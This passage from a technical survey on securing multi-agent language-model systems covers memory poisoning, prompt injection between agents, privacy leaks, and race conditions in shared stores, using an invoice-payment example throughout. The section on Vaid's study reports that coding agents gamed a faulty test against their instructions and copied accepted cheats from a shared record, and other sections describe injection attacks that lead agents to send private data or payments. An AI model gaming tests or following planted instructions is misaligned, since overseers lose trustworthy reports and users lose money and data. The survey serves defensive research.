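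A digital signature doesn't solve this, because it proves who wrote the note but not where the claim came from. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, therefore store links from each entry to the entries that were in the model's context when it was written. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the earlier entry influenced the new one. Risk levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry $c$ takes the highest level among the sources $p$ whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

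$$\text{risk}(c) = \max\{\, \text{risk}(p) \;:\; w(p,c) > \tau \,\}$$

If every link in a chain is above the threshold, by induction the last summary is at least as risky as the first source. A gate checks the labels before a sensitive action, such as a payment, and can block it.

The weights are hard to choose. The simplest method gives every source a weight of 1, which loses no labels but eventually marks most of the store as untrusted. A second language model can estimate each source's influence instead, but its estimates may fall as summaries build on summaries. In one simulated schedule, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30 percent weaker than the one before. The fifth link has a weight of about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would lose the label there. When no source exceeds the threshold, the system treats the entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default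 conservative, but treating the entry as untrusted would be safer, and they mention that a deployment can do this.

The tests of MemLineage are encouraging but small. With a scripted agent, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, while MemLineage stopped all three. With a real model in a deliberately vulnerable setup, attacks succeeded in all six banking cases without MemLineage and in none with it. In the ordinary setup, only one of the six attacks succeeded even without a defence.

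### Fides, CaMeL and the cost in completed tasks

Fides, Costa and colleagues' system, is designed to keep the main model's context trusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides puts the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or use a separate model with no tools to extract something from it. Fides checks the labels before each tool call.

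Costa and colleagues tested label checks on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Without the checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides. With them, none succeeded against either. However, Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to choose its labels without seeing the attacks first.

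The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Fides recovered part of the loss in three of the four areas. With the stronger o1 model, its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16. Many of the remaining failures in banking were by design, because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions.

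Even Fides does not provide full noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for practical use. Fides controls where data goes, but an observer could still learn something from which tools the agent calls.

CaMeL, an earlier system by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further in separating plans from data. One model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any untrusted text, and a second model, which has no tools, handles that text while the program runs. An interpreter tracks the origin of each value. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. But when Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with its policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5 percent), about half as many as it completed with the checks off.

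They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program may change a public variable only when a secret number is low. If the number is high, the program skips the change, and the variable keeps its "public" label even though its value reveals something about the secret. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that prevents such leaks, except that an observer may learn something from whether a program finishes. They proved noninterference in Lean for every program in the language that contains no endorsement. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with checks, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

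Both successes came from one task, in which the agent had to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the contents of the file. If the agent could not endorse the file, the attack failed, but so did the honest version of the task. An invoice team does this kind of work all day. Labels can ensure that a supplier's text never adds an unexpected step, but somebody still has to decide whether the bill is genuine. (Such cases also make the benchmark harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite the very bill the agent should pay, so no defence could complete the task.)

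Protecting each agent separately leaves another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL. The coordinating agent correctly treated a database entry as data, but then included it in a request to the agent that sends notifications. That agent took the whole request as its user's instruction and sent private data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this with separate channels between agents for instructions and data, and an interpreter that refuses any instruction derived from a tool's output.

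Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeLs and never with the two channels. These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so a determined attacker might do better. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeLs reduced the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. The loss seems to be shrinking as models improve, though it is still substantial.

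### Labels in a store that several agents use

Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory to future work. Their method depends on one agent calling another, which gives the interpreter a definite point to separate instructions from data. In a shared store, the agent that wrote an entry may have finished long before any agent reads it, and any number of agents may read it.

The label therefore has to stay with the entry, where agents can't change it. The software around the agent should compute the label from everything the agent has read in that session, not rely on the agent to name its sources. In the formal model of Fides, anything a tool writes to the datastore gets the combined label of everything that led to the write. In the experiments, however, small wrapper programs assigned labels each time a tool read something. If a wrapper treats every note by the Archivist as trusted, the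 original label is lost by the next session.

A single label for the whole store would be useless, since one supplier's email would make all of it untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labeling each memory item and never sharing highly sensitive items automatically between agents. The invoice team could also label each field, to separate the amount from free text such as the remark.

Mistakes also last longer in a store. If the company discovers that an invoice was fraudulent, it must find every summary based on it, including those written by agents no longer in the system. Derivation links make this possible within the store, but they don't track copies in agents' private memories. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends version history, expiry dates and rollback. It also warns that a tamper-evident record can show that an entry was changed but not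 whether its content is harmful.

Endorsements also remain valid after their first use. In PerMIT, once a user has approved an exact value for a tool, the agent may use it with that tool again without asking, whatever the task, the date or the other values in the call. An account number approved for one supplier could therefore be used in a payment to another. For the invoice company, an endorsement should name the supplier, the invoice and its version. The approval in R3 already names the version.

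Jiang and colleagues also let users share approvals, so that an entry needs no further confirmation once enough people have endorsed it. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut each user's approvals by 38 percent. They calculate that at most 0.9 percent of attempts to poison the memory would produce an entry that skips further confirmation, given their assumptions about how often reviewers notice poison. The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of a single model probably would.

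### Leaks between agents with permission to talk

Confidential information can also spread without any planted instruction. *Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces Terrarium, a test bench for studying this and other risks. In its demonstration, three agents schedule meetings. Charlie, the adversary, asks Bob whom he is meeting and when, supposedly to choose a convenient time. Bob replies with Alice's preferred times and the building where she has a meeting. No access rule stopped him, because he was allowed to know these things and to send messages. A label listing Alice and Bob as the only permitted readers of this information would have prevented the leak.

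Terrarium's blackboards are append-only, so agents can add messages but not change old ones. Agents first plan together on the boards and then act in a fixed order, with different tools available in each phase. The original study covers three cooperative scenarios and four attacks. According to UMass Amherst's *Terrarium Framework Documentation*, the scenarios are scheduling meetings, sharing an electricity grid and choosing outfits, and the software saves every board after each agent's turn along with all prompts and tool calls. It comes with 100 fixed seeds for repeating runs. These records and seeds make Terrarium well suited to paired runs, in which a researcher changes one message and compares everything that follows, as long as the model itself behaves repeatably.

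Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, measured how often such leaks occur. They used 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark covering healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and applied different checks to the recordings. The table shows the percentage of runs with a leak in each place:

| Check | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
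|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 2.9 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Every channel | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Nearly half of the runs had put protected information into shared memory, but an auditor who read only the final answers after filtering would think the problem almost solved. The numbers for the last row come from a replay, in which agents could not react to missing information. The strictest policy Li and colleagues tried also removed everything the agents were allowed to report. A better-tuned policy kept all the permitted information and left forbidden information in 1.7 percent of runs.

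Li and colleagues see these leaks as one form of "constraint drift", in which a safety rule gradually stops governing what agents do. A summary may omit the rule, a delegated task may come with more authority than intended, or information may pass through a channel that nobody checks. The records may lack the detail to show why an action was allowed, or agents may weaken the rule because doing so improves their results. For example, the company might tell its agents that payments over €5,000 need a manager's approval, but after the Archivist has summarized the instructions twice, the note might read "take care with large payments".

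Their remedy is to store each critical rule as a signed record with a version, a scope and an expiry date, and to check important actions against the current record instead of an agent's recollection. They discuss four objections:

- *Many instructions are too vague to formalize.* Li and colleagues would formalize only rules that decide whether a critical action may go ahead, and leave the rest to policy documents and people.
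- *Rules conflict.* They agree that someone has to set priorities, but want the choice to be explicit instead of leaving it to an agent.
- *Constant checking would make agents slow.* They would check only critical steps, such as deletions, disclosures and writes to memory.
- *The guarantees may be overstated.* They concede that checks can miss side effects, that labels may be incomplete and that attackers can find gaps. They claim only that an encoded rule should stay in force.

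These answers are reasonable for the €5,000 limit, which a program can test. They help less against the persuasive remark, because no program can test a rule such as "do not let the supplier's wording sway you". The company has to replace that rule with one about amounts and account numbers.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Labels based on origin are designed for danger that comes from an untrusted source. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found harmful influence among agents that would all count as trusted. Vaid gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent was considered to have cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

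The agents worked on private copies of the task and saw one another's work through a shared store. In the team experiments, the store was a file each agent could open to read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software usually marked each submission "accepted" or "rejected", depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Some experiments added a team chat. In every case, the agents read only what they were allowed to read.

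Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 percent of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then kept the same cheat in the record but added a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance, and the cheating rate fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

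The mark "accepted" seems to work partly as permission. When single agents with an empty record were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. The record also provides a working method, which would explain why rejection did not stop the copying.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous code of six neighbours with no marks. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, against 2 percent of the others. On the next problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In the smaller experiments, whether cheating carried over to a new problem depended on the conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took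 over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

Most of the 20,111 agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them worked on programming tasks with the same kind of fault. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Other models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

A warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted. Once the record marked it as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the warning. An honest agent's note in the record, explaining why it had given up on the task, made almost no difference. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

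The invoice company would face a similar risk if it used several Checkers and let them read one another's past decisions. If one Checker wrongly approved an invoice, another could treat that approval as a precedent, even with no outsider involved and every entry correctly labelled as a colleague's work. A read contract can prevent this by showing each Checker the invoice and the company's records, but not the other Checkers' approvals.

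## What goes wrong when permitted operations overlap in time?

A valid approval can go out of date before the payment goes out. Suppose the Checker approves invoice 17, and the Payer, a language model, needs twenty seconds to prepare the payment. In the meantime, the supplier emails a correction.

| Second | Event | Approved version | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Checker approves version 1, for €900 | 1 | 1 |
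| 1 | The Payer starts and reads the invoice | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | The Reader writes version 2, for €700 | 1 | 2 |
| 21 | The Payer pays €900 | 1 | 2 |

The run satisfies R3 as written, because the approval was current when it started the Payer, but the company still pays €200 too much. No agent wrote to a forbidden field, and no planted text misled anyone. The run breaks the stricter version of R3 in Marmsoler's notation at second 10, but enforcing that version would require something to stop the Payer in the middle of its work.

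### Stale triggers in Hearsay-II

The designers of Hearsay-II faced this problem in the 1970s, when they planned to run the system on several processors. Fennell and Lesser (1975) explain in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving* that a knowledge source usually ran some time after its condition was met. Other sources could write to the blackboard in between, so a source might start work on a syllable that another had since changed.

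One remedy was to let processes lock parts of the blackboard. A node lock gave a process sole use of one entry. A region lock covered an area defined by a level and a stretch of time, and also stopped other processes from adding entries there. Locks can cause deadlock, in which two processes each wait for something the other holds. Hearsay-II avoided this by letting a process request all its locks together and granting them in a fixed order. However, a process that followed links from entry to entry often couldn't know in advance which entries it would need. It could lock a large area to be safe, but then other processes had to wait.

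The alternative was tagging, in which a process marked the entries it relied on and carried on without locking them. If another process changed a marked entry, the system warned the process that had marked it. Before writing anything, a process locked its marked entries and checked for warnings. The condition program could also mark the entries that had triggered a source, so that the system would warn the source if they changed. A Payer with such marks would receive a warning at second 10 and could stop before paying.

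Fennell and Lesser simulated several processors on one machine, with eight knowledge sources working on a single spoken sentence:

| Processors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 1.00 | 1.98 | 3.84 | 4.36 | 4.20 |

With 32 processors, no locks and the whole sentence available from the start, the speed-up was about 12. Most of the difference probably came from removing the locks, because in another pair of runs that kept them, supplying the whole sentence at once raised the number of processors in effective use only from 5.3 to 5.6. The speed-up of 12 is an upper limit, though, since without locks the sources could have corrupted one another's work.

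At most 6 percent of lock requests had to wait, but with 16 processors a typical wait lasted about two seconds, nearly as long as a source's whole run. The sources locked a region when they started and released it only when they finished. Tagging would have caused less waiting, but it used more computing time and was hard to add to programs written without it, so most sources used locks. An agent that holds a lock while a language model writes would cause the same kind of delay.

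### Which agents can safely run together?

Databases handle overlapping work with transactions, groups of reads and writes that take effect completely or not at all. Ensor and Gabbe (1985), in *Transactional Blackboards*, designed transaction-based facilities for running knowledge sources in parallel.

It may also be possible to avoid conflicts by dividing up the work differently. In 1991, McManus, in *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, proposed two measures for comparing knowledge sources before anyone builds the system. Let $\text{In}_j$ be the set of fields that source $j$ reads and $\text{Out}_j$ the set it writes:

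$$\text{overlap}(j,k) = \frac{|\text{Out}_j \cap \text{Out}_k|}{\min(|\text{Out}_j|,\,|\text{Out}_k|)}$$

$$\text{dependence}(j,k) = \frac{|\text{Out}_j \cap \text{In}_k|}{\min(|\text{Out}_j|,\,|\text{In}_k|)}$$

(The printed formula for dependence has $\text{Out}_k$ in the denominator, but the explanation and the worked example both use $\text{Out}_j$.)

In the invoice team, the overlap is 0 for every pair because no two agents write the same field. Dependence is 1 from Reader to Checker, from Checker to Payer and from Reader to Payer. The Reader-to-Payer value indicates the conflict in the opening example. Giving each field a single writer, as R1 does for the status, therefore doesn't prevent timing errors.

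McManus applied the measures to part of an aircraft guidance system in which two sources each had a dependence of 1 on a third. They ran one after another, so parallel processing gained nothing. Merging two of the three sources reduced the remaining dependence to 0.57 and improved performance. The invoice company can't do the same, because merging the Checker with the Payer would give one agent control of both approval and payment.

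The measures help estimate speed, but a low value does not mean the overlap is safe. If two agents share only one field out of fifty, their dependence may be 0.02, yet that field could be the amount. Unless both measures are zero in both directions, at least one agent can affect what the other reads or writes in the store.

### Read, generate, write

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, adapts database theory to language-model agents. In each operation, the agent first reads some entries and the list of available tools, then takes seconds to minutes to generate its answer. Finally, the store applies all the agent's writes at one instant.

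The long middle phase gives other agents time to change data the agent has already read. The list of tools can also change, and some tool calls, such as payments, have effects that nobody can undo. Khan says the resulting errors, or anomalies, are versions of ones already known from databases. The new contribution is a set of machine-checked proofs about how to detect and prevent them.

Here is each anomaly as it might occur in the invoice team:

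| Anomaly | Short trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | The Payer reads €900. The Reader writes €700. The Payer pays €900. | The payment uses a replaced amount |
| Causal cascade | The Reader writes an invoice. The Checker approves it. The system undoes the Reader's write. | The approval remains, but its invoice is gone |
| Tool-effect reordering | The Payer calls the ledger, then the bank. The bank acts first. | The money leaves before the ledger can refuse the entry |
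| Phantom tool | The Payer plans to use a transfer tool. An administrator removes it. The Payer calls it. | The call goes to a tool that no longer exists |

Stale generation has an exact definition. It occurs when operations $i$ and $j$ belong to different agents, $i$ reads an entry that $j$ writes, and

$$\text{read}_i < \text{write}_j < \text{write}_i \quad\text{and}\quad \text{value read by } i \neq \text{value written by } j$$

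In the opening example the times are 1 < 10 < 21, and the values are €900 and €700.

Khan treats a fifth anomaly, split view, separately because it can occur only when the store has more than one copy. If one copy lags, two agents can read different amounts for the same invoice at the same moment. Sending all reads to one main copy prevents this.

### Why a snapshot is not enough

Giving each agent a snapshot ensures that everything it reads was current at the moment of reading, but this safeguard doesn't help the Payer. The amount was €900 at second 1, but that figure was out of date by second 21.

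Khan confirmed the problem with an automatic search of a small model. In the run it found, one agent reads an empty entry, another fills it, and the first then commits work based on the empty entry. The first agent's snapshot is correct throughout. Khan also proved that there are only two ways to avoid stale generation: either the entries an agent has read stay fixed until it commits, or no other agent gives them a different value in the meantime. A system can ensure this by locking the entries or by rechecking them at the end.

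Snapshot isolation, the usual database method, checks for conflicts at commit, but Khan's version checked only operations that wrote something, so it could miss conflicts affecting operations that only read. In one experiment, a reporter agent wrote a support ticket, a triager agent read it, and the reporter then rewrote it. The triager passed on a conclusion based on the old version without writing to the store, so no check took place. This happened in 3 of 100 sessions. A stricter method, serializable snapshot isolation, also checks operations that only read.

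### Five levels of protection

Khan arranges the anomalies into five levels, each of which prevents one more than the level below:

| Level | Newly prevented | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing | The default in some frameworks |
| L1 | stale generation | Three programs with machine-checked proofs, and experiments with live agents |
| L2 | causal cascade | A verified program, and sessions with real models replayed through the runtime |
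| L3 | tool-effect reordering | A verified program, tested in isolation, and a separate trial in LangGraph |
| L4 | phantom tool | A verified program, tested in isolation |

The proof for ordinary snapshot isolation at L1 holds only if every operation writes something. All the proofs for running code also assume that the programming language's own locks work correctly. The levels follow one of 24 possible orders of the four anomalies, and Khan doesn't claim it is the best one. The invoice company, for example, might want protection against reordering first, because its Payer both updates a ledger and sends money.

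The isolated tests used schedules designed to cause each anomaly. Each anomaly appeared in all 1,000 trials without protection and in none of the 1,000 trials with it. These tests show that the programs run as intended, but they don't measure how often such schedules occur in practice.

For L2, Khan ran 600 sessions on three models. A planner wrote a plan, an executor acted on it, and a supervisor could then retract the plan. The supervisor retracted it in none of the sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5 percent of those with GPT-4o-mini, and 44.5 percent of those with Llama 3.2, for a total of 120 retractions. Without protection, the executor's result remained every time, even though its plan had been retracted. Protection always removed the result, so the executor's work was lost in all 120 sessions. This had to happen if the program worked, because it automatically cancels anything based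 on a retracted plan.

The L3 trial used LangGraph's standard component for running tool calls. If a model requests several calls at once, the component runs them in parallel, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan gave models a five-step task that began with creating a database and ended with opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several calls at once in all 30 runs, and they took effect in the wrong order in 22 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one call at a time and had no such failures. The tool delays were simulated, but the component was the released version.

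The transcript listed the results in the right order even when the effects had happened out of order, so a person reading it would not have noticed the problem. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem in all 33 cases where a model had requested several together.

### How often it happens and what prevention costs

Khan measured stale generation in three workloads, with 100 sessions of each on GPT-4o:

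| Workload | What the agents do | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | One agent writes a plan, and the next carries it out | 1% |
| Triage | Three agents report, prioritize and resolve a ticket | 35% |
| Edit and review | Both agents read a document before either changes it | 100% |

The lowest and highest figures follow from the design of the workloads, since the agents take turns in one and must overlap in the other. Only the triage result could not be predicted from the design, and it describes a single arrangement of three agents.

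Other tests suggest that stale generation depends mainly on whether agents share data that can change. Khan built six scenarios from published framework examples. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the scenario with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. It also did not occur in 600 recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems, although the software could not interpret another 642 runs in the same collection. Few of the 600 runs had agents reading and then changing shared data, so they are weak evidence that a team built around a shared store would avoid the problem.

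Locking increased the cost of the triage workload to 1.6 times the unprotected cost on GPT-4o and 2.2 to 2.3 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added little or nothing on the other two workloads. The clearest increase measured for snapshot isolation was about 8 percent more tokens, on the plan-and-execute workload. That comparison had only 30 sessions per method. The test program also cancelled 5 percent of commits at random instead of waiting for real conflicts, so the figure depends on how often conflicts occur.

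Another experiment varied the number of conflicts among agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each cancelled commit required about one extra generation, so if 10 percent of commits fail, the token bill rises by about 11 percent. The invoice company can count its own conflicts, so this relationship is more useful to it than the 8 percent figure.

Measuring token use also leaves out lost work. In the edit-and-review workload, both methods reduced stale generation from 100 percent to zero, but only by discarding the reviewer's contribution in every session, which left no reviews in the store. A real system would have to run the reviewer again on the new text.

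### A to-do list that disappeared

Sometimes a later write destroys an earlier one, which is called a lost update. ByteDance's agent application deer-flow had a bug of this kind, which a user reported in May 2026. The application showed a to-do list while it worked, but the list vanished when the run ended.

Deer-flow is built on LangGraph, which by default replaces a field's old value with the new one. A later step in the program sent an update with an empty to-do field, and LangGraph overwrote the list without raising an error. Khan reproduced the loss on an unmodified copy of LangGraph, where two saved tasks disappeared.

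The remedy was a reducer, a small function that combines a new value with the old one. Khan proved that a LangGraph field that only adds items to a list never loses a contribution. With deer-flow's own reducer in place, both tasks survived, but that reducer then clashed with another component, which had declared the same field with a different type. Removing the reducer would have ended the clash but brought back the original bug. All components that use a field need the same rule for updating it.

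Letta's shared memory blocks can lose updates too. In each of six trials, Khan asked four agents to add their next step to a shared plan at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 were lost.

Khan places these failures at L0 and does not count them as stale generation in the strict sense. Letta, for instance, gives an agent the current text each time the model generates, but agents can still overwrite one another. An invoice team could lose entries the same way if several agents added to one supplier's list of invoices. The amount field needs a different rule because a correction is supposed to replace the old amount.

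### If the agent would have written the same thing anyway

In Khan's model, language models are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Real language models are not, which raises an objection to the definition of stale generation. An agent may read an old value and still write exactly what it would have written from the new one. The detector would then report an anomaly even though the old value made no difference.

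Khan accepts this objection but replies that the proofs don't depend on the assumption. They concern which values an agent read and when other agents changed them. The trace records these facts, and they are the same whether or not the model is random. Khan needs the assumption only for the further claim that the agent would have acted differently with the new value.

Khan tested that claim by giving agents the same task again with the newer value. In a controlled test on setting priorities, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In cases from the earlier experiments, the result depended on the agent's job:

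| Agent | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, assessing a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer, resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor, writing a text of its own | 0 of 100 |

In all these cases, the agent had originally read an entry before anyone had filled it in. A language model judged whether the free-text answers differed in substance, and a person who checked 60 of its judgments agreed with 59.

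Khan also points to software that records a workflow's steps and replays them after a crash, since replay requires deterministic behavior. This example supports the assumption less well than the measurements do, because replay only returns the answer the model already wrote and can't show what the model would have written from a newer invoice.

For the invoice company, the objection is mostly about repeated work, because R3 requires an approval of the current text even if the Checker would have approved both versions. For less critical work, Khan suggests using an agent's role to estimate how likely an old value is to matter, and repeating the work only when that is likely enough. This could save the editor many needless retries, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to send a payment.

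### Actions that cannot be undone

A system can discard an agent's planned writes, but it can't recall money that the agent has already sent. The main methods of handling overlap differ in how well they deal with this:

| Method | When the invoice changes during the Payer's work | If nobody can reverse the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Locking | The Reader waits until the Payer has finished | Works if the lock lasts until the money has gone |
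| Validation at commit | The Payer's work fails the final check | Works only if the payment comes after the check |
| Compensation | The payment goes out, and a later step tries to reverse it | Does not work |
| Gated tool calls | The system holds the payment back until its conditions are met | Prevents an early payment but cannot recall one |
| Mergeable data | A fixed rule combines the changes | Does not help |

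Locking is simple, but it blocks only changes to the store, so a supplier's correction may already be in the inbox while the Reader waits to record it. Validation makes nobody wait, and PatchBoard's test for stale views is one form of it. But under validation, a supplier who sends a correction every few seconds can keep the Payer starting over, in which case R3 would hold but the supplier would never be paid.

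SagaLLM, a multi-agent planning system, uses compensation, pairing each step with another that reverses it. In Khan's example, an agent books a flight for 14 June while the traveler is changing the date to the 21st. Compensation could cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee. Khan judges that SagaLLM prevents causal cascades only when every step can be reversed. A refund request to a dishonest supplier would not meet that condition.

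Atomix delays tool calls until the work has progressed far enough for them to go ahead. Khan estimates that it can reach L3 if developers state which actions depend on which, and that it offers less protection otherwise. Delay is the right approach for a payment, but like Ligatti and colleagues' monitor, it can't help when the agent needs the outcome before it can continue.

CodeCRDT lets agents write code in parallel using data types that merge changes automatically, so all copies end up the same. Khan places it at L0 but adds that this is not a low grade, because merging offers a different kind of guarantee. Merging suits additions to a list, but no general rule can merge €900 and €700 into the amount the company owes. Even with a list, if two agents each add a payment order, a perfect merge keeps both and the company pays the supplier twice. Khan describes all three placements as approximate.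 None of the systems prevents phantom tools.

The invoice company could combine validation with a delayed payment. The Payer would write a payment order that specifies the invoice version, and the store would check the version and record the order in a single step. Ordinary software would then send the money. In the opening example, the store would reject the order at second 21, and the Checker would have to approve version 2 before the software sent any money.

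A correction could still arrive after the store had recorded the order. The company would have to decide whether a correction cancels an order that hasn't yet gone to the bank. The software would have to check for cancellations and mark the order as sent in a single step, and give each order a number the bank recognizes so that a restart after a crash doesn't send the same payment twice. If the correction came after the money had left, the company could only ask the supplier for a refund.

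## How can a design or a running system be checked against its rules?

The invoice company's design now requires approvals and payment orders to name a version, and the store rejects any that are out of date. Before giving its agents access to a bank account, the company needs a way to answer three questions. Does every run the design allows obey R1, R2 and R3? Does the code follow the design? Did a given run, such as last Tuesday's payment of invoice 17, obey the rules?

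A model checker, or an Isabelle proof like Marmsoler's, checks the design, and a monitor checks the running system. Neither shows that the programmers built the system the model describes.

*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) points out that a run without violations proves nothing about later runs. However, a single violation of an ordinary temporal rule shows that the system as a whole does not satisfy that rule. If a model checker had passed the design, the violation also shows that the code does something the model leaves out.

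### A language model as a component that may do anything

Nobody can write down what a language model will do with every email, so a formal model can let the component produce any output its interface allows. For example, the Reader may put any text in the invoice at any time, and the Checker, once it has read an invoice, may approve it, reject it or do nothing. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as treating the language model as a non-deterministic oracle. The states of the formal model hold the task, the memory and the history of tool calls, and the model checker tries every choice the oracle could make.

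If R1 holds in such a model, it holds for any language model and any planted email, provided that the real interface allows nothing that the modelled one does not. The proof does not depend on how the language model was trained or how skilled the attacker is.

Leaving the Checker unconstrained in the model causes false alarms. If the company checks whether the Payer ever pays more than the purchase order allows, the model checker will quickly find a run in which the Checker approves €9,000 against an order for €900. The real Checker might reject that invoice every time, or a reassuring remark might persuade it to approve it, and the model can't show which would happen. Most liveness properties also fail, because an unconstrained Checker may never decide anything.

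The company can add the assumption that the Checker compares amounts correctly, but then the result holds only if that assumption is true. If an ordinary program makes the comparison instead, the model can represent it exactly. Another option in the survey is probabilistic model checking, which assigns each choice a probability and computes the chance of reaching an unsafe state. That seems more useful for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker who chooses the email also changes the probabilities.

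### Searching the invoice team's states

Consider the team before the repair, when the Checker writes a bare "approved" and this lets the Payer start. A state of the model has three parts:

- the current version of the invoice (1 or 2)
- the version the Checker last read (none, 1 or 2)
- the status (empty, rejected, approved on version 1, or approved on version 2)

The store in this design doesn't record which version an approval was based on, but the model must, because violations can't be detected without it. There are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible states.

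The Reader may replace version 1 with version 2. The Checker may read the current version and, once it has read one, may approve or reject. The Payer may pay whenever the status is "approved". Paying changes none of the three values, so the search only has to test whether the payment breaks R3. It begins just after the Reader has written version 1 and tries every move from every state it finds:

| Moves so far | New states (current version, last read, status) |
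|---|---|
| 0 | (1, none, empty) |
| 1 | (2, none, empty), (1, 1, empty) |
| 2 | (2, 2, empty), (2, 1, empty), (1, 1, approved on 1), (1, 1, rejected) |
| 3 | (2, 2, approved on 2), (2, 2, rejected), (2, 1, approved on 1), (2, 1, rejected) |

On the fourth move, the Payer pays from the state (2, 1, approved on 1), which violates R3. Two runs lead to that state. In one, the Checker reads, the Reader changes the invoice, and the Checker approves. In the other, the Reader changes the invoice just after the approval. The search has already tried every shorter run, so no violation takes fewer than four moves.

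In the repaired design, the store accepts an approval only if the Checker last read the current version, and it starts the Payer only if the approved version is current. The search now finds one more state on the fourth move, (2, 2, approved on 1), and none after that. In that state, the Checker has approved version 1 and has since read version 2 without deciding on it. A model that recorded only what the Checker last read would record this state as a proper approval of version 2. Of the 12 reachable states, only (1, 1, approved on 1) and (2, 2, approved on 2) let the Payer start, so R3 holds.

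The rule holds in the model, but the model treats starting the Payer and paying as a single step. It therefore leaves out runs in which a correction arrives during the twenty seconds the Payer spends preparing the payment. To include those runs, the model would need a separate value to represent a Payer that has started but not yet paid.

### TraceFix: repairing a design from its failures

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the cycle of searching and repairing. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a task description and lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the channels agents may use to send messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation close to pseudocode, with an "either/or" wherever the agent will have to make a decision.

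Software translates the result into TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and the model checker TLC tries every branch with every order of the agents' steps. TLC checks for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and locks still held or messages still unread when all the agents have finished. If it finds a failure, it returns the run that led there, and Claude changes the steps to prevent that failure.

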